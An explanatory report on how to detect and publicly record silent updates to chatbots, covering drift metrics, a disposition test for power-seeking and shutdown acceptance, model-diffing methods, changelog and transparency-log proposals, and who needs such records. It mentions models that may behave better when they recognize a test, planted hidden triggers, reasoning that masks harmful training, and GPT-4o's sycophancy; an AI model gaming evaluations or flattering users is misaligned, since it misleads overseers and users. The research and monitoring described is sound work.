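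These figures are for yes-or-no answers. With longer answers, a person or program first has to sort the replies into categories, such as "names President A" or "declines to compare the candidates". Mistakes in the sorting can look like changes in the chatbot.

### A single number for drift

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest a simple statistic for how much an update has changed a system:

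D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request of the kind the system normally receives, and t and t+1 are consecutive versions. g gives the type of outcome a version produces, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorizing an action. D is the share of requests for which the type of outcome changed. If it changed for 30 of 1,000 test requests, D would be 3%, and someone could check whether those 30 changes were improvements.

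The statistic would detect the change to Claude's instructions on children's medicine if Claude had stopped giving a dose and begun referring parents to a pharmacist. It would miss a change in an answer from President A to President B, because the chatbot answered the question both times. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend also scoring the answers for correctness. Such scoring works for the name of a president but not for a question on which people reasonably disagree.

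The formula also treats each version as if it always responded to a request the same way. A chatbot that declines a borderline request 30% of the time would have a D of 42% for that request when compared with itself. *RADE* is a conceptual paper and has no trials that measure this background level, so anyone using D on a chatbot would first have to measure it by running the same version twice.

### Kaplan's instrument

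Kaplan designed a test of this kind to account for chance. It measures a model's dispositions, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing harmful requests or accepting shutdown. The design is based on how laboratories check a scale. They weigh the same object twice, weigh objects of known mass, and then state the smallest difference the scale can detect.

The basic unit is a stem, a question meant to reveal one disposition. A language model rewrites each stem in six ways, and the model being tested answers all six. Thirty stems test whether a model declines power or resources that its task doesn't require, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A third set has 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, without paraphrases. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorts each reply into a category such as "seeks the resource", "declines" or "hedges".

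The paraphrases make a result depend less on one choice of words, but the six versions of a question are not independent evidence, because an error about the idea behind a stem may make all six answers wrong. Kaplan therefore calculates the uncertainty from whole stems rather than individual replies. In some comparisons, treating every reply as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of three.

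For the null test, every model answered every question twice. On the resources questions, the two runs typically differed by about three percentage points, although nothing had changed. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 set-ups, the number expected by chance.

Most of this noise came from the models' own randomness. When Llama classified 600 replies a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label, and classification accounted for at most 16% of the variability in the comparisons Kaplan analyzed. Asking more questions would therefore make the measurement more precise, but a better classifier would help little.

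To find out whether the test could detect real changes, Kaplan created changes of known size by training models on answers to 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. Kaplan compared each model with one trained only on correct answers to the same questions, which separates the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of extra training.

The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers or reply directly. The table shows how much less often it declined unneeded resources as the harmful share grew:

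| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct answers, but the same weights behaved very differently with reasoning off. In a separate experiment, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the gap at 75% from 21 points to 5, even though the researchers usually cut the model off before it had finished.

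Providers adjust chatbots' reasoning time without changing the model's name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 in January 2026. The effect of an earlier training change could stay invisible in the answers until the provider shortened the reasoning. The revision history would then show a sudden shift on a date when the model's weights hadn't changed. Testing with reasoning both on and off, where the service allows it, would reveal the training change sooner.

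When Kaplan's test detects no change, it bounds the size of the change it could have missed. With reasoning on, the 75% model was within about three points of the comparison model. For another model, Llama 3.1 8B, training on correct advice produced no detectable change on the resources questions, but the bound was 8.6 points. An entry reading "no change" would describe both results, although the test could have missed a substantial change in the second.

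The smallest change the test could reliably detect was about three points for Qwen with reasoning on, because that model gave the desired answer about 95% of the time and its replies varied little. For Qwen without reasoning and for Llama, it was between 6.5 and 11 points. Halving these figures would take four times as many stems. Changes in rare behavior are harder to detect, and a tester needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

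An overall score can hide a change too. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the combined score of the model trained entirely on harmful advice barely changed, while its score on the resources questions fell by about 18 points. A record with only one stability score per chatbot would not have shown that drop.

Kaplan tested two small models with downloadable weights but didn't test any updates made by a provider. Results from a hosted service would be noisier, since the unmodified Qwen's scores differed by up to three points between rented servers that were supposed to be equivalent. AI judges also rated the questions six out of seven for how likely they were to come from a test, and a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could pass. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results but couldn't rule it out.

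### Groups of questions that got worse

A fixed panel can only reveal changes in what its designers thought to ask about. Some methods instead search a large collection of answers for patterns that nobody specified in advance.

Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, looked for groups of similar examples on which an update had made a service better or worse. They studied six updates, three to services that label the contents of photos and three to language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3. They had correct answers to compare with for all the examples.

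Their software places similar examples close together and looks for groups where the old and new versions differ in accuracy. It then suggests a description of each group, such as "black and white photos". A person can correct the description and label a small sample of pictures to check that most of the group fits the description and that the group includes most of the pictures that do. The researchers then test whether accuracy in the group really changed, using a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups.

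The paper reports 63 statistically significant declines for the photo services. Google's service improved overall between November 2020 and February 2022, but its accuracy at recognizing people in black-and-white photos fell by 17.7 percentage points. A newspaper using it to search an archive could have found the newer version worse. The paper describes all 63 declines as cases where an update helped overall but hurt one group. That can't be true of any at EveryPixel, the smallest of the three services, because its overall accuracy fell slightly.

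The language-model results are closer to what a record of chatbot answers would contain, but much weaker. OpenAI's update raised GPT-3's average score on 4,470 questions by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its answers improved on 21.2% of the questions and got worse on 14%, changes that partly offset each other in the average. Geography improved most and basketball declined most, but there were only 57 basketball questions, and none of the declines for the three language models was statistically significant.

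The groups also left most of the changes unexplained. For the photo services, they accounted for 5% to 17% of the variation in how the update affected individual examples. A list of groups is therefore a useful summary of some changes, but it is not as complete as a Wikipedia diff.

### Software that looks for unexpected differences

Newer methods don't need correct answers to check against, so they can pick up changes in tone, format or advice. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to two models. A language model listed the differences between each pair of replies. Software then grouped similar differences and turned each group into a claim, such as "Model A uses more tables".

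The check used 500 prompts that had played no part in producing the claims. An AI judge looked at each new pair of replies and decided whether the behavior appeared and, if so, in which model it was stronger. Each claim was then measured by how often the behavior appeared and, when it did, how often it was stronger in the predicted model. An average over all replies could easily have hidden the harmful advice from one deliberately altered model, which showed up in only 3.4% of the new pairs but always on the predicted side.

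Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025, and found differences they describe as previously undocumented. They confirmed two of these by counting formatting marks, which requires no AI judge. The share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Users might well notice these changes, but the counts don't measure whether the facts in the tables differed.

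The method missed a change that researchers had planted by training a version of Google's Gemma model to assume that its user was a woman. The software correctly reported that this version gave shorter, less detailed replies, but it did not detect the assumption about gender. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out that assumption, and even on those it rarely appeared. A few questions about what to wear to a wedding might have helped more than a larger set of ordinary questions.

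Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes software that writes such questions itself. An AI agent sends prompts to two models, reads the replies and decides what to try next, for up to ten rounds. It is instructed to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and it can finish by reporting no difference.

Google DeepMind reports that when the agent was given the same model twice as a check, it seldom claimed to find a difference. Another check was to plant a difference with a known trigger. One model was instructed to reply in French to any prompt under 30 words. An agent found that the model answered short English prompts in French, and put the limit at about 175 characters. In general, the agents were better at finding what had changed than at identifying the conditions that triggered it. They also missed Gemma's assumption about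 gender.

In tests on real models, the agents found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide-prevention resources when it refused to help with weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm. Few people designing a panel would have thought to test for this difference. However, another Gemini model picked this finding as one of the three most interesting from nearly 50, and the researchers only spot-checked the results.

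These agents are seriously limited in tracking silent updates because they need to question both versions. In tests with subtle planted changes, an agent that could question only the altered model usually did worse. After a silent update, outsiders can still use Kempf and colleagues' method if they saved the old replies to a fixed set of prompts, but an agent can't ask new questions of a version that is no longer available. Agents are therefore more useful for comparing two snapshots while both are still available.

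### Comparing the models' internals

Providers can keep both versions of a model and compare their weights and internal calculations directly, which AI researchers call model diffing. According to GreaterWrong's *Model Diffing*, the term comes from an analogy with software, where engineers review each set of changes instead of rereading the whole program.

A list of changed weights would be exact but meaningless to a reader, so researchers look for patterns in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in the activations, and that researchers can identify the subject from these traces with simple tools.

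Another approach exaggerates the change so that rare behavior becomes common enough to see. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification*, which presents preliminary results, does this with the scores that each version gives to possible next tokens:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

For example, suppose a harmful reply scores 7 points below a safe one, and an update narrows the gap to 6. At a temperature of 1, the chance of the harmful reply rises from about 0.09% to 0.25%, and a tester might need hundreds of attempts to see it once. With α set to 5, the gap shrinks to 1 point and the harmful reply appears 27% of the time. Nobody uses the amplified model, so the tester still has to measure how often the behavior occurs in the deployed one.

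In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, a paper from Anthropic's research program, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models with different designs. Their software learns a dictionary of features, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable idea. It reserves part of the dictionary for features found in only one of the two models. When they compared Meta's Llama with Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, one of the features specific to Qwen was linked to support for the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

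The researchers verify a feature by turning it up or down inside the model and checking whether the answers change as expected. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when they turned the party feature up and answered more truthfully when they turned it down. The equivalent adjustment had almost no effect on Llama. In a second comparison, the method found a copyright-refusal mechanism in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that the researchers had not known to look for.

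Jiralerspong and Bricken found that most of the features the method flagged as specific to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. They therefore recommend using it to find leads, which researchers then have to test. Which leads it found also depended partly on chance. The broad Communist Party feature appeared each time they trained the dictionary, but some narrower features did not.

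Kaplan's internal measurements had a similar weakness. They revealed the change that Qwen's reasoning had hidden. But training on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, and it didn't make the model behave any worse. If a company published only this reading, the public could mistake a harmless update for a dangerous one.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before the April 2025 release. Their own technique compared models from different developers, so it is untested on an update of that kind. In preliminary experiments, it had difficulty comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself, the comparison a history of one chatbot would need most often.

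## What would a workable public record contain, and who would keep it?

AI companies can compare the internals of two versions of their own models, but a public record would have to rely on what they publish and what outsiders can measure. Such a record could have three levels, from easiest to hardest:

- **Component log:** a dated list of which parts of the service changed.
- **Text diffs:** the exact words added to and removed from system prompts and other published texts.
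- **Measured changes:** how the answers to a question panel shifted, with margins of error.

### What exists at each level

OpenAI's February 2026 note about GPT-5.2's thinking time is close to a good component log. OpenAI dated each change, named the affected settings and admitted that one cut was a mistake. A researcher can use it to set aside results collected with the Extended setting between January 10 and February 4. But OpenAI published the note late and didn't give the size of the cuts.

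Companies need a list like this for their own use. OpenAI could not have restored the previous GPT-4o within about a day in April 2025 without knowing what it had been running before. Publishing the list would take little new research. The main problem is that companies rarely log changes to routers and classifiers, and don't disclose which snapshot is behind a chatbot. A changelog that software could read automatically would also let outsiders save every entry as it appeared, but Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine companies offered one.

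OpenAI's Model Spec and Willison's Git history of Claude's prompts already provide most of what is needed for text diffs. But some of the text to compare is missing, including most other companies' prompts and Claude's tool descriptions.

Without published prompts, people have to use leaks. During the sycophancy episode, Willison (2025) published a diff of two leaked GPT-4o prompts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The older prompt included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", while the newer one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The older phrase looked like the cause, especially as an OpenAI employee had just blamed a system message. OpenAI later said that the phrase was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. A full history of the prompt would have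 immediately shown how long the phrase had been there, but it would not have revealed the training change.

Measured changes are the least developed level. Companies compare new models with old ones in system cards, and researchers have run their own panels, but nobody regularly publishes before-and-after results for each update to a chat app.

### Proposals for behavioral changelogs

In April 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, called on AI companies to publish a changelog with each model card, showing how performance had changed on individual tasks. The source for this is gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Proposes AI Model 'Changelog' for Task-Level Performance Tracking* (2026), an AI-generated report on Mollick's post on X. The report also cautions that companies would have to agree on a set of tasks, and that a list covering thousands of them would be too long to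 use.

*Your Model Update Is a Breaking Change* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog tianpan.co, made a more detailed proposal the same month. It says a good entry gives numbers from a fixed set of tests, such as "median response length on the eval suite grew 14%". A developer whose app displays replies in a small box can act on that figure, but not on "improved verbosity calibration".

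The blog also recommends separate figures for different topics and formats, because a model can improve by 2% on average while getting 30% worse for one group of users. For example, average accuracy would rise by 2 percentage points if accuracy fell by 30 points for a group that makes 5% of requests and rose by about 3.7 points for everyone else.

Another useful figure is the number of "negative flips", questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Apple researchers have used this measure to study updates to language models. Counting negative flips would have revealed the new mistakes that the GPT models made on the medical exam in 2023. With a chatbot, though, some flips happen by chance, so the count would need an accompanying null test.

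tianpan.co's *The AI Changelog Problem* (2026) adds a template, written for teams that share prompts within a company. Each entry has test results from before and after the change, three to five sample questions with the old and new answers side by side, advice on what users of the prompt need to do, and the date when the old version will disappear. The suggested overlap is 14 days for a minor change and at least 30 for a major one, close to the 15 and 30 days in GSA's March 2026 draft.

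Side-by-side answers are easy to understand, but a company that chooses its own examples will be tempted to pick flattering ones, as OpenAI may have done with its cycling question for GPT-5.6 Sol. Choosing the examples at random from the panel would avoid this.

OpenAI staff have also worried that an entry could mislead by oversimplifying. Ted Sanders of OpenAI wrote that the company had long wanted to describe each model's differences but didn't want to "give false confidence with a shallow story" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Sanders added that training is partly a process of discovery and that OpenAI often didn't know exactly what would come out. This is a good reason to avoid broad claims such as "more helpful", but a weaker reason to withhold a count if the company publishes the questions and margins of error with it.

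### A sample entry

The GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025 is a useful test of what an entry could contain because OpenAI later explained the update in detail. The table shows how an entry might have looked in early May 2025 and how much of it OpenAI could have written on the day of the update.

| Field | Entry | Could OpenAI have filled it in on April 25? |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Release began April 24 and finished April 25, 2025 | Yes |
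| Surface | ChatGPT only, not the API | Yes |
| Snapshot | No public identifier | Yes, by giving the new version one |
| Component | Model weights, and when the model saves memories | Yes |
| Reason | To make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data; training added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Yes |
| Measured differences | Generally good results in automated tests and a small user trial, with no figures; sycophancy not measured | Partly, because it had results but none for sycophancy |
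| Known limits | Excessive flattery and agreement; some testers had felt that the behavior was slightly off | Partly, because it knew of the testers' doubts |
| Rollback | Corrective prompt on April 27; return to the previous version began April 28 and took about 24 hours | No, but it could have named the version it would return to |

OpenAI could therefore have completed five of the eight fields that day and started two more, but it published much less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the new version was available only in ChatGPT, that OpenAI was not sharing benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify, and that it had not yet posted a changelog.

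The release note was public by the next day, when LatestLY's *OpenAI Releases Improved GPT-4o With Memory Saving, Enhanced STEM Problem-Solving* (2025) quoted it. The note did not mention the new reward.

Even a complete entry would not have listed sycophancy among the changes to GPT-4o, since OpenAI hadn't measured it. But the reason field might have prompted people to test for flattery that weekend, because they would have learned from it that OpenAI had started rewarding answers that users liked.

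The empty snapshot field limits what outsiders can still test. In March 2025 OpenAI planned to release a dated snapshot of its improved GPT-4o within weeks. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, reports that OpenAI had still not released one for the later version. The most recent fixed snapshot dates from November 2024, and OpenAI removed the alias chatgpt-4o-latest on February 17, 2026. Outsiders can no longer put new questions to the sycophantic version or to the one it replaced. They can only measure the difference using answers that somebody saved at the time.

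### Which changes should trigger an entry?

A company can't run a large panel after every small edit, so a workable record needs rules for which changes to publish and which to test. Abraham and Bucknall propose three disclosure triggers to replace vague terms such as "material change":

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark results shift beyond a set threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety questions, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
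| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a set threshold, for example in meaning or in how often they follow a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | The company changes a system prompt, classifier, search system, router, tool, computing budget or tokenizer | Log the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because nobody has to measure anything. It would cover the cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time, as well as a prompt edit made just before an election, which no current law clearly covers.

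Abraham and Bucknall don't include new model weights in their list of components, so retraining a model without changing its name would require disclosure only if tests detected a large enough shift in capability. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o in April 2025 looked good, so that update might well not have required disclosure, while the corrective prompt two days later would have needed a log entry. Adding weights to the list would close this gap with almost no extra work.

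The other two triggers depend on thresholds. Abraham and Bucknall call theirs illustrative and leave open which behaviors matter and how much drift is too much. A single threshold would also work badly across topics. A two-point shift in how often a chatbot uses tables is trivial, but the same shift in how often it gives the wrong voter registration deadline could affect many thousands of people.

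A company that knows the 1,000 prompts an auditor uses to measure drift could also tune its model to keep those answers stable while others change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a set the company has not seen. They expect this to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

A test question sent to a hosted chatbot reaches the company's servers, so it is secret from the company only until its first use. Replacing the question restores secrecy but prevents comparison with earlier versions, which never answered the new one. If the questions are never published, readers have to trust the tester.

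A mixed panel would handle most of this. The tester could publish half the questions and keep the other half secret, replacing some of the secret ones every few months. Before retiring a question, the tester would ask the same version of the chatbot both the old question and its replacement, so that the two series overlap. The tester would then publish the retired question with all its answers. If answers to the public questions stayed the same for a year while answers to the secret ones shifted, that would suggest the company had tuned its model to the public set, provided the two halves covered similar topics.

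### What a hash proves

Readers also need a way to check a record, particularly the parts written by the company. Abraham and Bucknall point to Replicate's hashes as the best existing tool. If two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical.

A hash has a narrow use, though. It can't show how large a change was, because changing one comma in a prompt produces a completely different hash, just as replacing the whole model does. As in the GPT-5 example, a hash of secret weights also doesn't cover the prompt or classifiers, and outsiders still have to trust the company's claim that it is running the hashed version.

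Even Replicate, which requires a 64-character version ID for most models, lets developers call more than 100 by name alone, according to its *Official models*. Replicate keeps these models up to date, so each name works as an alias for the latest version. The list includes one of Meta's Llama models.

Hashes can also make secret test questions more trustworthy. A tester could publish the hash of a question file before using it and release the file a year later. Anyone could then compute the file's hash and confirm that the tester had not changed the questions after seeing the answers. A company could do the same with a system prompt it wants to keep private temporarily. It would need to add random characters to the prompt before computing the hash, or people could confirm guesses about the text by hashing them.

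### Published numerical precision

Together AI publishes a table of the models it hosts, including each one's numerical format. Some use 4 bits per weight and others use 8. If the company moved a model from 8 bits to 4, the model's answers might change even though its name stayed the same, and a dated copy of the table would help explain why.

Outsiders can partly check these entries because many of the models have downloadable weights. They can run a copy in the stated format and compare its answers with the hosted version's, using a method such as Model Equality Testing. That method is less reliable at detecting small differences in precision, so a match would only modestly support the published figure.

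### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

OpenAI has corrected old release notes without marking the changes, and at least one entry first appeared in an outside copy days after its stated date. An append-only log would make these edits visible. Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch false security certificates.

A certificate is a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created false ones for Google and other sites. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates. Major browsers now expect evidence that a website's certificate is in these logs, and website owners can search them for certificates they never requested.

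A log protects its entries in several steps:

1. The operator computes a hash of each entry.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and computes a hash of each pair, repeating this until only one hash is left.
3. It signs and publishes that final hash, which depends on every entry.
4. As the log grows, anyone who kept an earlier final hash can ask for proof that the newer log still contains all the old entries unchanged.

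To prove that one entry is in a log of a million, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes.

Apple uses a similar log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple adds the hash of each software release to a public log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. The phone sends a request only if a certificate from the server's hardware shows that the server is running software from the log. This prevents Apple from handling requests with unlogged software, as long as the hardware and the phone's own software work as designed.

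A chatbot company could log a hash and date for every change to its weights, prompts and classifiers. This would stop the company from rewriting or backdating entries, but not from leaving a change out. Apple's hardware check solves much of that problem. Copying it would take much more work than publishing a log, because the check would have to cover every part of the service that can alter an answer. The check also wouldn't show whether a logged change had made the answers better or worse.

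### The provider as keeper

Only the provider knows about every intentional change and the reason for it, so no component log could be complete without its help. The provider can also compare the old and new versions before release, while both are running, without the message limits that outsiders face in chat apps.

A company also has reason to leave regressions out of its record, because listing them gives critics and competitors material to use against it. OpenAI's notes on recent updates rarely mention any. Companies also don't know about some changes when they happen. Anthropic could not have logged its 2025 routing fault on the day it began, because its engineers had not noticed it.

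### An independent archive

An outside archive can save what companies publish and ask chatbots the same questions on a schedule. Existing projects already do parts of this job: Releasebot copies release notes, Willison's program checks Claude's prompts daily, and the Internet Archive saves old web pages. Abraham and Bucknall used the Internet Archive to see what companies' documentation contained one, three, six and twelve months before they scored it.

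These efforts depend on a few people and websites, and any of them could stop. A lasting archive would need steady funding, permission to test the apps, and enough accounts to question them. Even then, its staff could only guess at the cause of most changes. Its main advantage would be that it has no product to defend, but if AI companies funded it, it would have to show that they didn't influence its choice of questions.

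### Businesses that build on the model

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) makes businesses that use a model in their own products responsible for checking its updates. Each business writes a "production contract", a set of measurable rules for how the model must behave. It groups its tests by risk and runs each one several times. A "compatibility gate" then compares the results with the contract and holds back an update that fails.

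One example is an assistant that writes code for a company's servers. Its database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, its structured data must follow the required format every time, and security checks must find no violations. The assistant must meet all three requirements, however high its average score.

A small trial ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models through the website, three to five times each. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable between models, while structured data changed more. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in information that the prompt had not requested. Either change could break a product that expects a fixed format.

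Sonnet 4 also wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. Chishti and colleagues suggest an unannounced infrastructure change, but they saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance is at least as likely.

The same randomness makes it hard to set a passing threshold. A model that succeeds 90% of the time falls short of a 95% standard, but it will pass five runs out of five in 59% of trials. Requiring 100 passes out of 100 would be too strict, because a model that follows the format 99% of the time would fail 63% of such trials. Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and list better ones as an open problem.

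A gate also works only if the business can refuse the update. The business can delay moving from one fixed snapshot to the next, but when a provider changes a service already in use, tests can detect problems only after the change. The business can then rewrite its prompts or switch to another model.

Businesses are the best judges of which changes matter in their own work, and they have a financial reason to keep testing. But they have little reason to publish the results, which may reveal how their products work. A hospital also wouldn't test what the same model tells voters.

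The most practical arrangement is for providers to publish the component log and prompt texts, and for an independent archive to save them and run the public panel. Businesses could contribute test questions from their fields without revealing their products. If the archive found a clear shift in answers on a date with no entry in the provider's log, it could publish the discrepancy and ask the provider to explain it.

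## Do the benefits for oversight outweigh the costs?

A component log, published prompts and an independent question panel would all cost money to maintain, and people could misuse what they contain. The benefits of the log and the prompts clearly seem to outweigh these drawbacks, because companies already have the information and several groups need it. Measuring changed answers after every update is harder to justify, because measurements are the most expensive part of the record and the easiest to misread, and some of the people who need a record could manage without them.

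### Researchers who need to repeat results

Scientists have the best-documented need for revision histories. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, the providers had deprecated (retired or scheduled for retirement) at least one model version used in 71.6% of those papers, and had shut down at least one used in 34.3%. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from these companies had been shut down, so nobody could rerun that part of the work through an official service.

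Only 14% of the mentions of these models gave an exact snapshot. Many of the others gave a family name such as "GPT-4". If providers published a dated history of which snapshot each alias pointed to, and authors reported the dates of their experiments, readers could often work out the version from the alias and the date. Dong and colleagues propose a checklist for papers that includes the exact version, where the authors accessed it and how others could repeat the work after that version is retired.

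Recording which model version was used doesn't keep that version available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of the eight model variants tested were unavailable a month later. The provider's error message gave an exact retirement date and a reference number, as much detail as a log entry could be expected to include, but the study was still impossible to repeat. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) raises the same concern about medical research, even when authors properly report the model, version, date and prompts.

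Retired models are also only one of several obstacles to reproducing research. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce software-engineering studies that used OpenAI's services. The team started with 69 articles and partially reproduced only two. It concluded that this research has largely the same problems as other studies in its field. A better revision history would therefore probably have made only some of the remaining studies reproducible.

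Measurements would help researchers judge how much an old result might have changed. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, GPT-4's typical error on one task varied by up to 9% over 18 months and GPT-3.5's by up to 19%. Models fine-tuned for the task still varied by 13%. A chemist could use figures like these to decide whether a small difference between two methods was likely to last. But a public panel is unlikely to include that chemist's task, so a dated log would be more useful for most researchers.

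### Businesses whose products break

A change that most users would never notice can break a business's working product. In the small trial by Chishti and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 wrote code that signaled errors with a different type of exception than earlier models had used. A program that catches only the old type could crash, even if the new code is just as good.

Chishti and colleagues argue that release notes describe general improvements and can't cover every customer's rules on formatting, errors or business logic. A public panel would have the same limitation. Businesses have to test their own products whatever the provider publishes, and repeated testing costs money and slows their releases.

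A plain log would still save engineers time. When a test fails, the cause could be new weights, a stricter safety policy, different server software or chance. If the log shows that the provider changed a classifier that morning, engineers know where to look first. If a complete log shows no changes, they can start with their own code. A list of which components changed and when would be almost as useful here as measurements of how behavior changed, provided the company published it within hours instead of weeks.

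### Courts that need to know what a user was talking to

Lawyers have already used the history of a behavior specification as evidence. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They amended the suit in October, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). Their lawyers' account, set out in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, relies partly on changes to OpenAI's guidelines for its models. TIME also quoted the 2022 version:

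| Version | Guidance on suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse, for example by replying "I can't answer that" |
| May 8, 2024 | Let users feel heard and don't change or quit the conversation, but don't encourage or enable self-harm |
| February 12, 2025 | Take extra care and try to prevent imminent harm; according to the complaint, the subject was no longer on the list of disallowed content |

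The family alleges that these edits put engagement ahead of safety. No court has found this, but the dated texts made it possible to argue about specific wording. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*, the suit also cited OpenAI's published test results in the GPT-5 system card as evidence of weaknesses in the testing of GPT-4o.

The complaint describes the February edit as "reprogramming", but a changed guideline doesn't prove that the model changed. A court would also need to know which version of GPT-4o answered Adam, because OpenAI updated the model in January and March 2025 without changing its name. A component log could provide the dates of those updates. To find out whether either update changed how GPT-4o responded to a suicidal teenager, the court would need answers from the versions before and after it, or OpenAI's internal tests.

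Courts can order companies to hand over private records. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that a federal court upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs, with identifying details removed, in copyright litigation. Demands for chat logs raise a privacy problem, and OpenAI objected when The New York Times asked a court to make it keep all user content indefinitely. A public version history avoids this problem because it contains no conversations. The history would be most useful early in a case, when people may need some evidence before a court will order a company to disclose more.

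A public revision history cannot recover a conversation that the user didn't save. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes a New York case in which an expert witness had checked calculations with a chatbot but couldn't remember the prompts or explain the chatbot's sources. Even knowing the exact model version would not have let the court reconstruct that conversation.

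### Regulators and journalists looking for steering

A plain log is least useful to people checking whether a company is pushing a political or commercial agenda. "System prompt edited" could refer to xAI's instruction for Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased or to a corrected spelling mistake, so readers need at least the wording of the edit to tell which it was.

Changes to a published prompt can raise questions that can't be resolved without examining the chatbot's answers. For example, the Fable 5.1 prompt that Willison compared with its predecessor tells Claude to keep disclaimers and caveats brief. After seeing the diff, a health regulator might reasonably ask whether Claude's warnings about medicines had become shorter or disappeared. The regulator would need both old and new answers to investigate.

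A provider can also steer users without leaving a trace in its published prompt. Suppose a retailer pays a provider to recommend its products more often. A diff reveals the arrangement if the provider edits the public prompt, but if it changes the training or an unpublished instruction about search results, someone has to notice that the retailer now appears in 40% of answers instead of 15%. The New York Times detected Grok's rightward shift in 2025 by repeating the same questions. Measuring changes in answers is worth the cost here because a company that wanted to steer its users would be unlikely to log the change.

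### People attached to a chatbot's personality

Some users experience an update as the loss of a companion. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. The researchers analyzed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about two services, comparing the 30 days before and after a major update:

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
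|---|---|---|
| The update | The companion app removed erotic roleplay | OpenAI launched GPT-5, reportedly colder and less flattering |
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

De Freitas (2026) notes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the distress was concentrated among users who saw the chatbot as an attachment figure, someone they relied on for comfort and security. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their chatbot more than any other technology on the researchers' list, with only a pet ranking higher.

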